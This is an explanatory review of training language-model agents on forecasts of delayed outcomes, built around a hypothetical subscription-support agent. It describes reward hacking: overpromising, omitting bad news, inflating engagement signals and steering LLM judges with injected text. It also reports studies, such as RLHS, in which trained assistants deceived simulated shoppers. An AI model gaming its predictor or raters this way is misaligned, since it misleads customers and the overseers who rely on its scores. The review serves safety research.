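# Incentives to manipulate outcome predictors or influence delayed outcomes when AI agents are trained on long-horizon goals

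## How can an agent be rewarded for results that arrive after its work ends?

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores what the agent does and adjusts the agent so that it tends to score higher. This is easiest when the score is available immediately, as when code passes or fails its tests. But many of the results people want from agents arrive later. A customer who gets help in January might decide in December whether to stay. A business that an agent runs may take a year to turn a profit, or may never do so. These are delayed outcomes, meaning results in the world that become known only after the agent has stopped working on the task.

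A developer who wants to train an agent for a delayed outcome can wait for the outcome or score the agent on a forecast of it. An agent scored on a forecast gains whenever the forecast is optimistic, even if the optimism is unwarranted. If the developer waits and scores the actual result, the agent gains from anything that brings that result about, including pressuring the people involved or changing how the result is counted. Research on these problems includes work on reward tampering (interference with the process that computes the score) and performative prediction (forecasts that change what they forecast).

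### The training loop

An agent's *policy* is its learned way of choosing actions. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, whose parameters determine how likely each next word or software command is, given everything so far. An *episode*, or rollout, is one run of the agent on a task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on both the bot and the user. The *reward* is the number the training program assigns to what the agent did, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, often with later ones discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that comes after fifteen steps adds 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, to the return.

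Then comes the update. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods, the program shifts the parameters after each episode so that actions with high returns become more probable and actions with low returns less so, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. A newer method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the attempts:

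advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of its group

Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The calculation doesn't include the reason an attempt earned a high reward, so if flattery and competence both precede good scores, training strengthens both.

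Now suppose a company that sells yearly subscriptions trains a customer-support agent. Each episode is one conversation with a new customer, and the company's real objective is for customers to renew after twelve months. The company also has an *outcome predictor*, which estimates the probability of renewal from the record of the customer's first week (the transcript, a satisfaction rating, logins, and reopened tickets). This company is hypothetical, but *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions about referral programs. The paper's offline benchmark grades a single response without continuing the dialogue, so it does not directly measure whether the customer's problem was solved, let alone whether the customer renews a year later.

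### What a year's delay does to training

If the company trains on renewals alone, it has no labels for the first year. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) argues that the length of the delay matters less than the number of decisions made without feedback, because a popular recommender system can make millions of predictions about a new item during a week's delay. A support agent that serves 1,000 new customers a day will have served 365,000 before the first renewal decision.

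Each label also carries little information about the quality of support, because customers also leave over prices, competitors and new jobs. If better support raises the renewal rate from 70% to 72%, the company needs roughly 8,000 customers in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably, and that comparison only shows which of two fixed ways of providing support is better.

Rare successes cause a different problem. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated small business, points out that a small group of rollouts may contain no success, so the update has nothing to compare. With a 5% success rate and groups of four, that happens about 81% of the time. In the simulation, the program can restore the business to a given morning and run the policy from there four times with the same random events ahead, which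 a company can't do with real customers.

The company keeps updating the agent while it waits for a result. An old conversation shows what an old version of the agent should have done more of, and the current version may no longer behave that way. Engineers call this lag staleness and count it in updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found in controlled runs that a larger lag slows early learning. In *GAC* (2026), established methods for handling old rollouts fell four to five points of accuracy behind on one model at a lag of 16, and GRPO without correction collapsed at 32. The method that *GAC* proposes stayed stable at both lags, so staleness can be partly corrected. But 32 was the longest lag in that test, and some of the training systems that *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) surveys cap the lag or avoid it altogether. A renewal that comes a year later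 arrives 365 updates late even if the company updates its agent only once a day.

### Waiting, forecasting and approval

The company can wait for the results anyway. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with forecasting questions instead of customers. At 20:00 each day, the system gave the agent questions that were due to resolve the next day and stored its rollouts. At 20:30 the following evening, it looked up the answers, filled in the rewards and only then updated the model. Eight days of this training improved the accuracy and calibration of three small open models. Yet even with a one-day delay, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer when the system checked, so it discarded them. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. The wait is short where people react quickly, and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, already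 trains on the responses of live users. For renewals, waiting means that events up to a year away can affect the update for a ten-minute conversation (the "incentivized episode" lasts a year).

The company can instead base the reward on the forecast. If the predictor reads the record on day seven and outputs 0.81, the reward is 0.81. Medical researchers do something similar when they use cholesterol as a surrogate for later heart disease. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later, and *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates 60-day engagement from the days of listening recorded so far. The method is now a core part of a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. The paper also cites an example closer to the support agent, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues (2024) that optimises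 a fitted function of short-term outcomes in place of customer retention.

The remaining option is to reward the agent according to an overseer's approval, meaning the overseer's judgement of how useful the agent's action is likely to be. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds such an approval term to the immediate reward and trains the agent on each step alone, ignoring the rewards of later steps. The overseer can be a person, a language model or even a prediction market, and can put any amount of effort into the judgement, but it may not use the action's observed consequences.

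An overseer's approval is a kind of forecast based only on the agent's reply. The outcome predictor also uses the customer's response over the following week, which makes it better informed but gives the agent more inputs to influence.

### Language models as forecasters

Rewarding an agent based on forecasts makes sense only if the forecasts are good. Over the past two years, several groups have trained language models to forecast, using events that have already resolved. The model sees only information from before a cutoff date and gives a probability *p* that the event will occur. The training program then scores *p* against the outcome (*y* = 1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), commonly with the negative Brier score, −(*p* − *y*)². If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest at *p* = *q*, so the forecaster does best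 by reporting the probability it has reason to believe. The support agent's reward, by contrast, is the forecast itself, so a higher forecast always gives it a higher reward.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their best version had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. The results were sensitive to the training algorithm. Standard GRPO produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts within ten points of 0 or 100%, and removing the division by the standard deviation of the rewards cut that to 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show why in *AlphaBet*: the division can weight some outcomes more heavily than others, so that the report that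 scores best is no longer the true probability.

Later results are stronger. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 resolved events. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model of the same family seven times its size. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, similar training on about 10,000 questions made an open model perform about as well as the best general models of the time. The system in *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) outperformed four frontier models at about 5% of the inference cost, although it only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256). In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from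 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That comparison is somewhat loose because the human baseline dates from 2024.

A company could use the same method on its earlier customers. It could also score forecasts from several dates against one outcome, as Ye and colleagues did to get 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events. For example, it could score forecasts made on days 7, 30 and 90 against whether the customer renewed.

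*Future-as-Label* is limited evidence that the renewal predictor would work, because its horizons run from days to several weeks rather than a year. Its outcomes, such as elections and court rulings, are also independent of the model, whereas the renewal predictor would have to grade the work of an agent whose training rewards it for raising the grade.

### The objective, the measurement and the forecast

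The company's real objective, the measured outcome and the forecast are easy to confuse. The objective is for customers to choose to renew after a year. The measured outcome is a "renewed" entry in the billing database on day 365. The forecast is the number the predictor gives on day seven.

The measurement can fail to match the objective. A customer who means to cancel but cannot find the button is billed for another year and counted as retained, while someone who lets an account lapse and signs up again the next day from a work address is counted as lost. The forecast can also fail to match the measurement. An enthusiastic new customer may leave because their firm closes, and one who complains throughout the first week may stay for a decade.

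A forecast can also match the database perfectly and still be a poor measure of the objective. A predictor trained on billing records will learn that customers who never find the cancellation page tend to be recorded as renewals, and it will score their conversations highly. Rewarding an agent based on a forecast therefore preserves faults in the measurement and adds the predictor's own errors.

### Which incentives exist, and which ones an agent acts on

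An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if being able to set that variable would raise its expected reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the agent's decision can influence the variable, and gives a test that uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A control incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. In the paper's example, a recommender is rewarded for clicks, which depend on the posts it chooses and on the user's opinions. The posts also affect those opinions, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. The opinions the user held beforehand affect clicks too, but the choice of posts can't influence them, so the system has no control incentive over them.

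For the support agent, the diagram depends on how the company rewards it. If the company waits to see whether the customer renews, arrows run from the conversation to the customer's attitude, then to the renewal record, then to the reward. The agent then has a control incentive over both the attitude and the record. If the company bases the reward on the forecast, the path runs from the conversation to the first week's record, then to the forecast, then to the reward. The renewal is no longer on the path, and the customer's attitude affects the reward only as far as it shows in the first week. If the reward depends on an overseer's approval, the path runs through the overseer's opinion of the reply, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agent keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever approves.

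Everitt and colleagues suggest a different use of prediction. They would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the original, uninfluenced user, so changing the user's opinions would not affect the reward. The support company's predictor, by contrast, uses a week of behaviour from a customer whom the agent has already influenced.

A path shows that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is or whether an agent will act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* to the extent that a behaviour would raise performance, and *pursued* if the learner shows that behaviour. For example, the support agent might be able to raise its forecasts by asking unhappy customers to hold their complaints until the second week. The incentive to do so is present if first-week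 complaints lower the predicted chance of renewal. Training may still not produce the behaviour if the agent never tries it, has too little data to learn that it raises the forecasts, or finds an easier way to score well.

Good behaviour under one training method does not guarantee good behaviour under another. Krueger and colleagues built small test problems in which a learner could do better by changing its future data. Learners trained with ordinary methods did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that replaced the worse-scoring learners with copies of the better ones, the learners often did exploit it, although the reward had not changed.

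## Why does rewarding a forecast teach an agent to make the forecast optimistic?

Suppose the support company fits a predictor to last year's customers and it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 60% of the customers with a 60% forecast renewed, and likewise at every other level of forecast. But those customers all talked to last year's version of the agent. Training changes the agent's conversations and the first-week records they leave, and a record that used to go with an 80% renewal rate may no longer do so.

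Suppose for simplicity that the predictor's only input is whether the customer reports being satisfied in the first week. Under the old agent, half the customers do. Of those, 80% renew, compared with 40% of the others, so the average forecast and the actual renewal rate are both 60%.

Suppose training produces an agent that overpromises. When a customer needs a feature that the product lacks, the agent says the feature will arrive next month. As a result, 90% of customers report satisfaction, and the average forecast rises sixteen points to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%. The half who would have been satisfied anyway still renew at 80%, and the tenth who remain unhappy still renew at 40%. But the other 40% of customers discover the promise was false, and only 30% of them renew. The actual renewal rate therefore falls four points to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 56%.

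Any change in the forecast splits in the same way:

change in forecast = change in actual renewals + change in the predictor's error

The error here is the average forecast minus the actual renewal rate. It was zero under the old agent, so in the example 16 = −4 + 20. The agent's reward depends only on the left-hand side. How the sixteen points divide depends on how many of the newly satisfied customers go on to renew, and the predictor has no information about that on day seven:

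| Renewal rate of the newly satisfied customers | Forecast | Actual renewals | Real gain (points) | Gain in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 76% | +16 | 0 |
| 60% | 76% | 68% | +8 | +8 |
| 40% | 76% | 60% | 0 | +16 |
| 30% | 76% | 56% | −4 | +20 |

An agent that fixed these customers' problems might produce the top row, and it would get the same reward as the overpromising agent, which produces the bottom row.

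The same thing happens within a single update. Suppose four similar customers want to export their data, which the product can't do directly. In the first two conversations the agent admits this and the customers leave unhappy. In the third it finds a workaround, and in the fourth it falsely promises an export button. The rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.6, so the advantages are −0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.2. Training pushes the agent away from admitting the limitation, and toward the false promise as strongly as toward the workaround. Workarounds exist for only some problems, but the agent can make a promise in any conversation, so over many updates false promises may well get more reinforcement.

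A predictor can also be too pessimistic. A customer who hears in the first week that a feature will never arrive might give a poor rating, then adjust their plans and stay for years. The forecast for that customer is too low, and training on it discourages the agent from being candid. Because training encourages behaviour that makes forecasts too high and discourages behaviour that makes them too low, forecasts tend to drift above the actual outcomes.

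A predictor that also takes the transcript as input would account for the false promise if the old records contained enough false promises along with their results. If the old agent rarely made any, the closest examples in the data may be promises that the company kept, and those customers probably renewed at a high rate.

### When a better forecast means more renewals

Economists and statisticians call this kind of predictor a *surrogate index*. It estimates a long-term outcome from short-term measurements, usually so that a company or a medical researcher can judge an experiment early. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives the two assumptions the index needs to be valid. *Surrogacy* means that once we know the index, also knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help us predict the long-term outcome. *Comparability* means that the relationship between short-term and long-term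 outcomes is the same in the old data as in the new.

In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), surrogacy is *A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. For the support company, *A* is the version of the agent, *Y* is renewal, *S* is the first week's record and *X* is what the company knew about the customer beforehand. Surrogacy requires that two customers with the same background and the same first week have the same chance of renewing, whichever version they talked to. Overpromising breaks this condition, because satisfied customers of the old agent renew with probability 80%, while only 52 out of every 90 satisfied customers of the new agent renew, or about 58%. Comparability fails too, because the company fitted its predictor to records in which satisfied customers renewed 80% of the time.

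Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. The overpromising agent meets two of them, because satisfied customers still renew more often than dissatisfied ones (58% against 40%) and the agent raises satisfaction. It violates the third, which requires that at any given level of the surrogate, people who received the treatment do at least as well as people who didn't. A company can measure first-week satisfaction on day seven, but it has to wait for renewals to check the third condition.

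The paradox rarely occurs in practice, according to people who run online experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from fifteen online platforms and four universities. Most participants did not consider reversals of sign between short-run and long-run effects a common problem, and they thought the public literature exaggerates them because reversals are interesting. Netflix researchers looked at 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks as at two months.

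The exceptions the participants named were changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. In one case, Facebook took a random group of users and removed several quality terms from their ranking formula, including the one that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Clickbait is fairly similar to overpromising, since the headline offers more than the article delivers.

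Optimizing a forecast has also worked in the support company's own line of business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) worked with *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. They used six months of revenue and reading behaviour to predict long-term revenue, then chose the policy with the best predicted results. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, this policy performed indistinguishably from one fitted to the real long-term results. They estimate that the approach brought in $4–5 million more over three years than the newspaper's existing practice.

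Optimising a forecast can work, and the Globe's project suggests that it is more likely to when the possible actions are few, mislead no one and have been tested. The only action in its first experiment was to cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks, and its second had six actions, including a thank-you email and a $20 gift card. None of these gives subscribers a false belief about what they are buying. The researchers also observed half a year of behaviour under randomly assigned offers. By contrast, a language model chooses among all the replies it could write, many of which the company has never tried on anyone, and gets its reward after a week. The workshop's reassuring figures likewise come from changes that product teams proposed one at a time, whereas training searches through far more candidates.

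The predictor's data source also matters. The support company fitted its predictor to ordinary past records, but the workshop's participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

### Gaming and improvement

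Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called *strategic classification*. A bank, employer or university uses a formula to judge people, and people who know something about the formula change what it measures. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) gives the example of two students who want to get into a good college. One improves by studying harder, while the other games the system by moving to a weaker school to get a better class ranking. Researchers usually distinguish improvement from gaming by separating features that cause the outcome from features that only accompany it.

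Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make this exact. A person with features *x* faces a scoring rule *f* and picks the change *a* that maximises *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the score minus the cost of making the change. The improvement that the rule brings about is

*I*(*f*) = average true outcome after people respond to the rule − average true outcome before

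If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement; otherwise, it incentivises gaming. In the overpromising example, *I* is −4 points, so by this definition the support company's reward incentivises gaming. In the table's second row, where renewals rise to 68%, the reward counts as incentivising improvement, although half of the rise in the forecast is error. For a developer deciding how far to trust the forecast, the sizes of the improvement and the error are more useful than the label.

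Removing every input that doesn't cause renewal is not guaranteed to solve the problem, and it is not always necessary. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only a consequence of the true outcome and people still improve, because the easiest way to change that consequence is to change its cause as well. Suppose the renewal predictor counts only logins, which are a sign that customers are happy but don't make them happy. If the easiest way for the agent to get more logins is to solve people's problems, rewarding logins will improve the service. If it is easier to ask customers to log in every morning and check on their ticket, rewarding logins will increase logins without improving the service.

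Some inputs to a forecast can't be sorted cleanly into those that cause the outcome and those that don't. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often can't change an observable feature directly. Instead, they change something unobserved that affects it, and that change may or may not affect the outcome. For example, a satisfaction rating rises both when the agent fixes the problem and when it falsely says that a fix is on the way, so the question of whether satisfaction "causes" renewal has no single answer.

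Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that reliably incentivises improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. The support company would therefore have to know what happens to renewals when an agent deliberately changes each input. A good fit to old records isn't enough to show this, and learning it generally takes experiments.

Timing makes gaming even more attractive. In the model in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (Xie, Tan and Zhang, 2024), honest effort raises a person's qualifications gradually, and people discount distant rewards, so they may not make the effort. The support agent's reward has a sharper cutoff. If the agent spends twenty minutes teaching a customer to build reports, and the customer first needs a report in March, the benefit counts only to the extent that the predictor can forecast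 it in the first week of January, whereas a cheerful false promise shows up in the satisfaction rating the same afternoon.

The analogy with strategic classification has limits. Unlike a student who changes their own record, the support agent changes the customer's. Most models in this literature also assume that people know the rule and choose the best response to it. The support agent does not need to know anything about the predictor, because training reinforces whatever replies score well.

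### Ways to raise the forecast

The agent can raise its forecasts honestly by fixing an import error, explaining a confusing bill or talking a customer out of a plan that doesn't suit them. The customer then uses the product more and is less likely to leave, and the first week's record reflects this. The company's hopes for forecast rewards depend on such opportunities being common and easy for the agent to find.

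The agent can also produce the signs of success directly. Customers who log in often tend to renew, partly because people with more free time or a greater need for the product do both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such shared causes makes forecasts overstate long-term effects, so engagement can rise while retention falls. The agent could exploit this by sending customers morning reminders to log in. If the predictor counts only reopened tickets, the agent could also tell customers to open a new ticket when an old problem comes back.

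Leaving out bad news is an easier way to raise the forecast, and the agent doesn't have to say anything false. The agent may know that the introductory price ends in April, or that the company is about to retire a feature the customer relies on. If it doesn't mention this, the first week goes smoothly. The predictor can't easily penalise the omission, because a transcript in which the agent hid a problem can look just like one in which there was no problem.

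The agent may also stumble on inputs where the predictor makes errors, which every learned model has. A phrase that happened to appear in the transcripts of loyal customers might add several points to the forecast wherever the agent puts it. When the predictor is a language model, text in the transcript can also act as an instruction to it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which specially optimised text steered language-model judges toward the verdict an attacker wanted. This work shows that the weakness exists, but an attacker supplied the text, so it doesn't show that a policy would find such text during ordinary training.

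Finally, if a person or a language model makes the forecast, the agent can try to persuade them, for example by ending each conversation with a confident summary of how well everything went. The best-known evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human-style feedback made models more convincing without making them more correct. A later critique, *is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, examined the code for one of the paper's tasks, in which a model answers questions about a story and argues for its answers. The judge never saw the story, and the model saw such a short extract that in 86–88% of cases it couldn't have worked out the answer. When the critics used a newer model and made some smaller repairs, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model learned little. When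 they also supplied the full story, accuracy rose to over 70%.

The critics reran only one setting, did not repeat the human study, and accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result still helps show when agents act on that incentive. A judge can reward only plausibility unless they can see the relevant facts, in which case they may reward correctness. Giving the judge the story fixed this in the story task. But a judge who estimates renewals on day seven can never see the most important facts, because they concern the next 358 days.

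### An experiment with shopping assistants

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the mechanism. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in which raters compare a model's answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices and trains the model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that such judgements can mislead when the consequences come later. The rater is in effect an outcome predictor whose prediction depends on what the model has just said.

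Liang and colleagues call a rating of this sort *foresight* feedback. *Hindsight* feedback is a rating that people give after seeing real or simulated consequences. To define the difference, the paper first takes the value of everything that happens to a person after the conversation, which is the discounted sum of their rewards, Σ γᵗ*r*. Let EU(*s*, *z*) be the expected value of this sum when the world is really in state *s* and the person leaves the conversation in state of mind *z*. Then:

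foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states *s* that the person now believes possible

expected hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the states *s* that a separate world model considers possible

The state of mind *z* appears in both values because what people hear affects what they do next. In the foresight value, *z* also determines what they think the world is like, so the assistant can gain from their false beliefs.

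A customer might want an 8K television when the shop has only 4K models. The paper's scale gives +1 for buying a product with the required feature, −1 for buying one without it and 0 for buying nothing. If the assistant claims that a set is 8K and the customer is 90% sure it is, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so foresight feedback favours the lie. A world model that uses the product list gives the lie a value of −1 and honesty a value of 0.

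The paper also proves that more hindsight brings ratings closer to the person's true preferences. After *N* steps of hindsight, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most proportional to γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ), and ordinary RLHF is the case *N* = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a week of hindsight lowers this limit by only about 7%, and a year lowers it by about 97%. These are worst-case limits, and a week of evidence may be more informative in practice, but they suggest that ratings of a year-long outcome could still be quite wrong after seven days.

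Liang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace in which the assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the assistant, decided which of three products to buy, if any, and judged which of two shops had given better service. Each product had eight features that the customer couldn't see, and the assistant had data on most of them. When the customer also cared about price, the score for buying a product with the right feature was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and kept 1,200 further scenarios for testing.

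The researchers trained some assistants on feedback that customers gave immediately after choosing. For others, customers gave feedback after finding out whether the purchase had the required feature, which the paper calls partial hindsight. In a third condition, customers received full information. The researchers used both PPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score, and DPO, in which the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

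With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' real utility fell. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. A customer who bought nothing would have had a utility of 0. Since no purchase can have a utility below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. With partial hindsight, ratings stayed high and utility reached +0.18. The gap between ratings and utility was wider under PPO than under DPO, as one would expect if a policy that can keep trying new answers finds more ways to please the rater.

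Tests with real people gave similar results. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and had them shop in ten of the test scenarios, half with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on partial hindsight. The participants rated the assistant, found out what they had bought, then rated the assistant again and decided whether to keep the product.

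| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Share who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column matters most to anyone who plans to use early ratings as a reward. Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the other in none. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out.

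A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied the information Llama-3-8B had about a feature the customer wanted, and counted how often the model said that the cheapest product had it. After training, that rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product did have the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model had been told that the feature was absent. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs changed much less than its statements did, so it seems to have kept most of its knowledge about the products but largely stopped reporting it.

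The same study tested for *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more frequent and more harmful with training. Before training, it was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility, similar to the effect of unsupported claims. After training, the drop was 0.89, and paltering was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. A language model labelled the text, and people asked to label similar text often disagreed with one another, so these figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims.

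Although the assistants were trained only in the marketplace, the effects carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the assistants trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original models, and those trained with hindsight did better. In the published version of *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add restaurant recommendations and online course advice, and report the same pattern there and on two further benchmarks.

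### How far the shopping results carry over

These experiments show a model acting on an incentive that could otherwise only be inferred from the definitions, and they include a control group that differs in the relevant respect. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, and the outcomes came from a product table. Liang and colleagues did check the simulated customers against 30 people. In all ten scenarios, the simulated customers preferred the same shop as the majority, and they made the same purchases 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a majority vote hides the people who saw through the assistant. Participants in the main study spent imaginary money for about five minutes. The assistants were also small models that are now old. A more capable model might better understand that customers will eventually find out what they bought, but its reward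 under immediate feedback wouldn't depend on that, and it would be able to lie more convincingly.

The simulated delay was also short. A television's resolution is already fixed on the day of the sale, and the customer only learns it later, whereas a customer's decision about renewing in December isn't settled in January. The marketplace therefore tests whether training exploits a rater's ignorance, but not how large the effect would be with a statistical predictor and a year of intervening events.

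Feedback given in hindsight can also be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on partial hindsight recommends a $950 model and says it is the only suitable one, although the shop has another for $770. The customer finds that the racks adjust and is pleased. Since the feedback covers only the product the customer bought, the assistant is not penalized for hiding the cheaper model.

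The method's central requirement is that the simulated state of the world does not depend on what the assistant said. If the world model makes the same mistake about televisions whatever the assistant says, the assistant can't increase its reward by influencing the mistake. This is easy to arrange in a shop, because the product table doesn't change during the conversation, and a developer who uses a language model as the world model can leave the conversation out of its prompt. It is harder for renewals, because the customer decides whether to renew and remembers what the agent promised, so a simulation that leaves out the conversation can't predict whether this customer will stay. If the simulation includes the conversation, it must model how the customer reacts to the agent's words over a year, and the agent can then get reward by finding words that keep the simulated customer loyal but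 would drive a real one away.

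## How does optimising against a learned predictor of success go wrong?

The overpromising agent earned high forecasts because the predictor overrated one behaviour. Even when the predictor has no such bias, forecasts can be too high because the company keeps whatever scores best.

### Selection alone

Suppose the company has 100 candidate versions of the agent and keeps the one with the highest forecast. The candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecast is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the forecasts have variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast averages about 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that forecast, or about 1.77. If the company could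 see the true values, it would pick a candidate whose true value averaged 2.51.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both means are zero:

expected true value = forecast × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

A single week may reveal little about a decision a year away, so the renewal predictor's errors could be much larger than in this example. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, the winning forecast is about 7.9 but the winner's true value is 0.8.

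In the first example, the company could correct for this by halving every forecast. The winning forecast would then be right on average, but the same candidate would win and would still be worth only 1.77. Halving the forecasts would have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

So far the company is disappointed but not worse off, because the true value still rises with the forecast. *Overoptimization* begins when pushing the forecast higher makes the true value fall. This requires errors that are rare and very large, or errors that tend to accompany bad behaviour. Independent, normally distributed errors can't cause it.

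### Rare, large errors

Suppose instead that the predictor is exactly right about 999 candidates in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 20 units. A batch of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing an overrated one, which wins regardless of its true value. The winner's average true value is about 2.3. In a batch of 1,000, the chance rises to 63% and the winner's average true value falls to about 1.4, even though its average forecast rises.

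A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When a predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, a wider search keeps finding larger ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the search eventually achieves nothing if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the company demands higher forecasts, the average true value of the candidates that qualify falls back to the average of all candidates. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the average true value keeps rising.

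Kwa and colleagues also looked at two open reward models, which scored tens of thousands of random strings and chat-model outputs. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. A renewal forecast is also bounded, since it can't exceed 100%, and a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic result.

The favourable theorem may not apply in practice, because it assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption. It fails for the overpromising agent, since the replies that raise its forecasts most also lower renewals. Capping the score doesn't help either if worthless answers can reach the cap.

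### Distance from the original policy

Training shifts a whole policy instead of picking from a list, so researchers need a measure of how far it has gone. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)] over outputs *x* written by π

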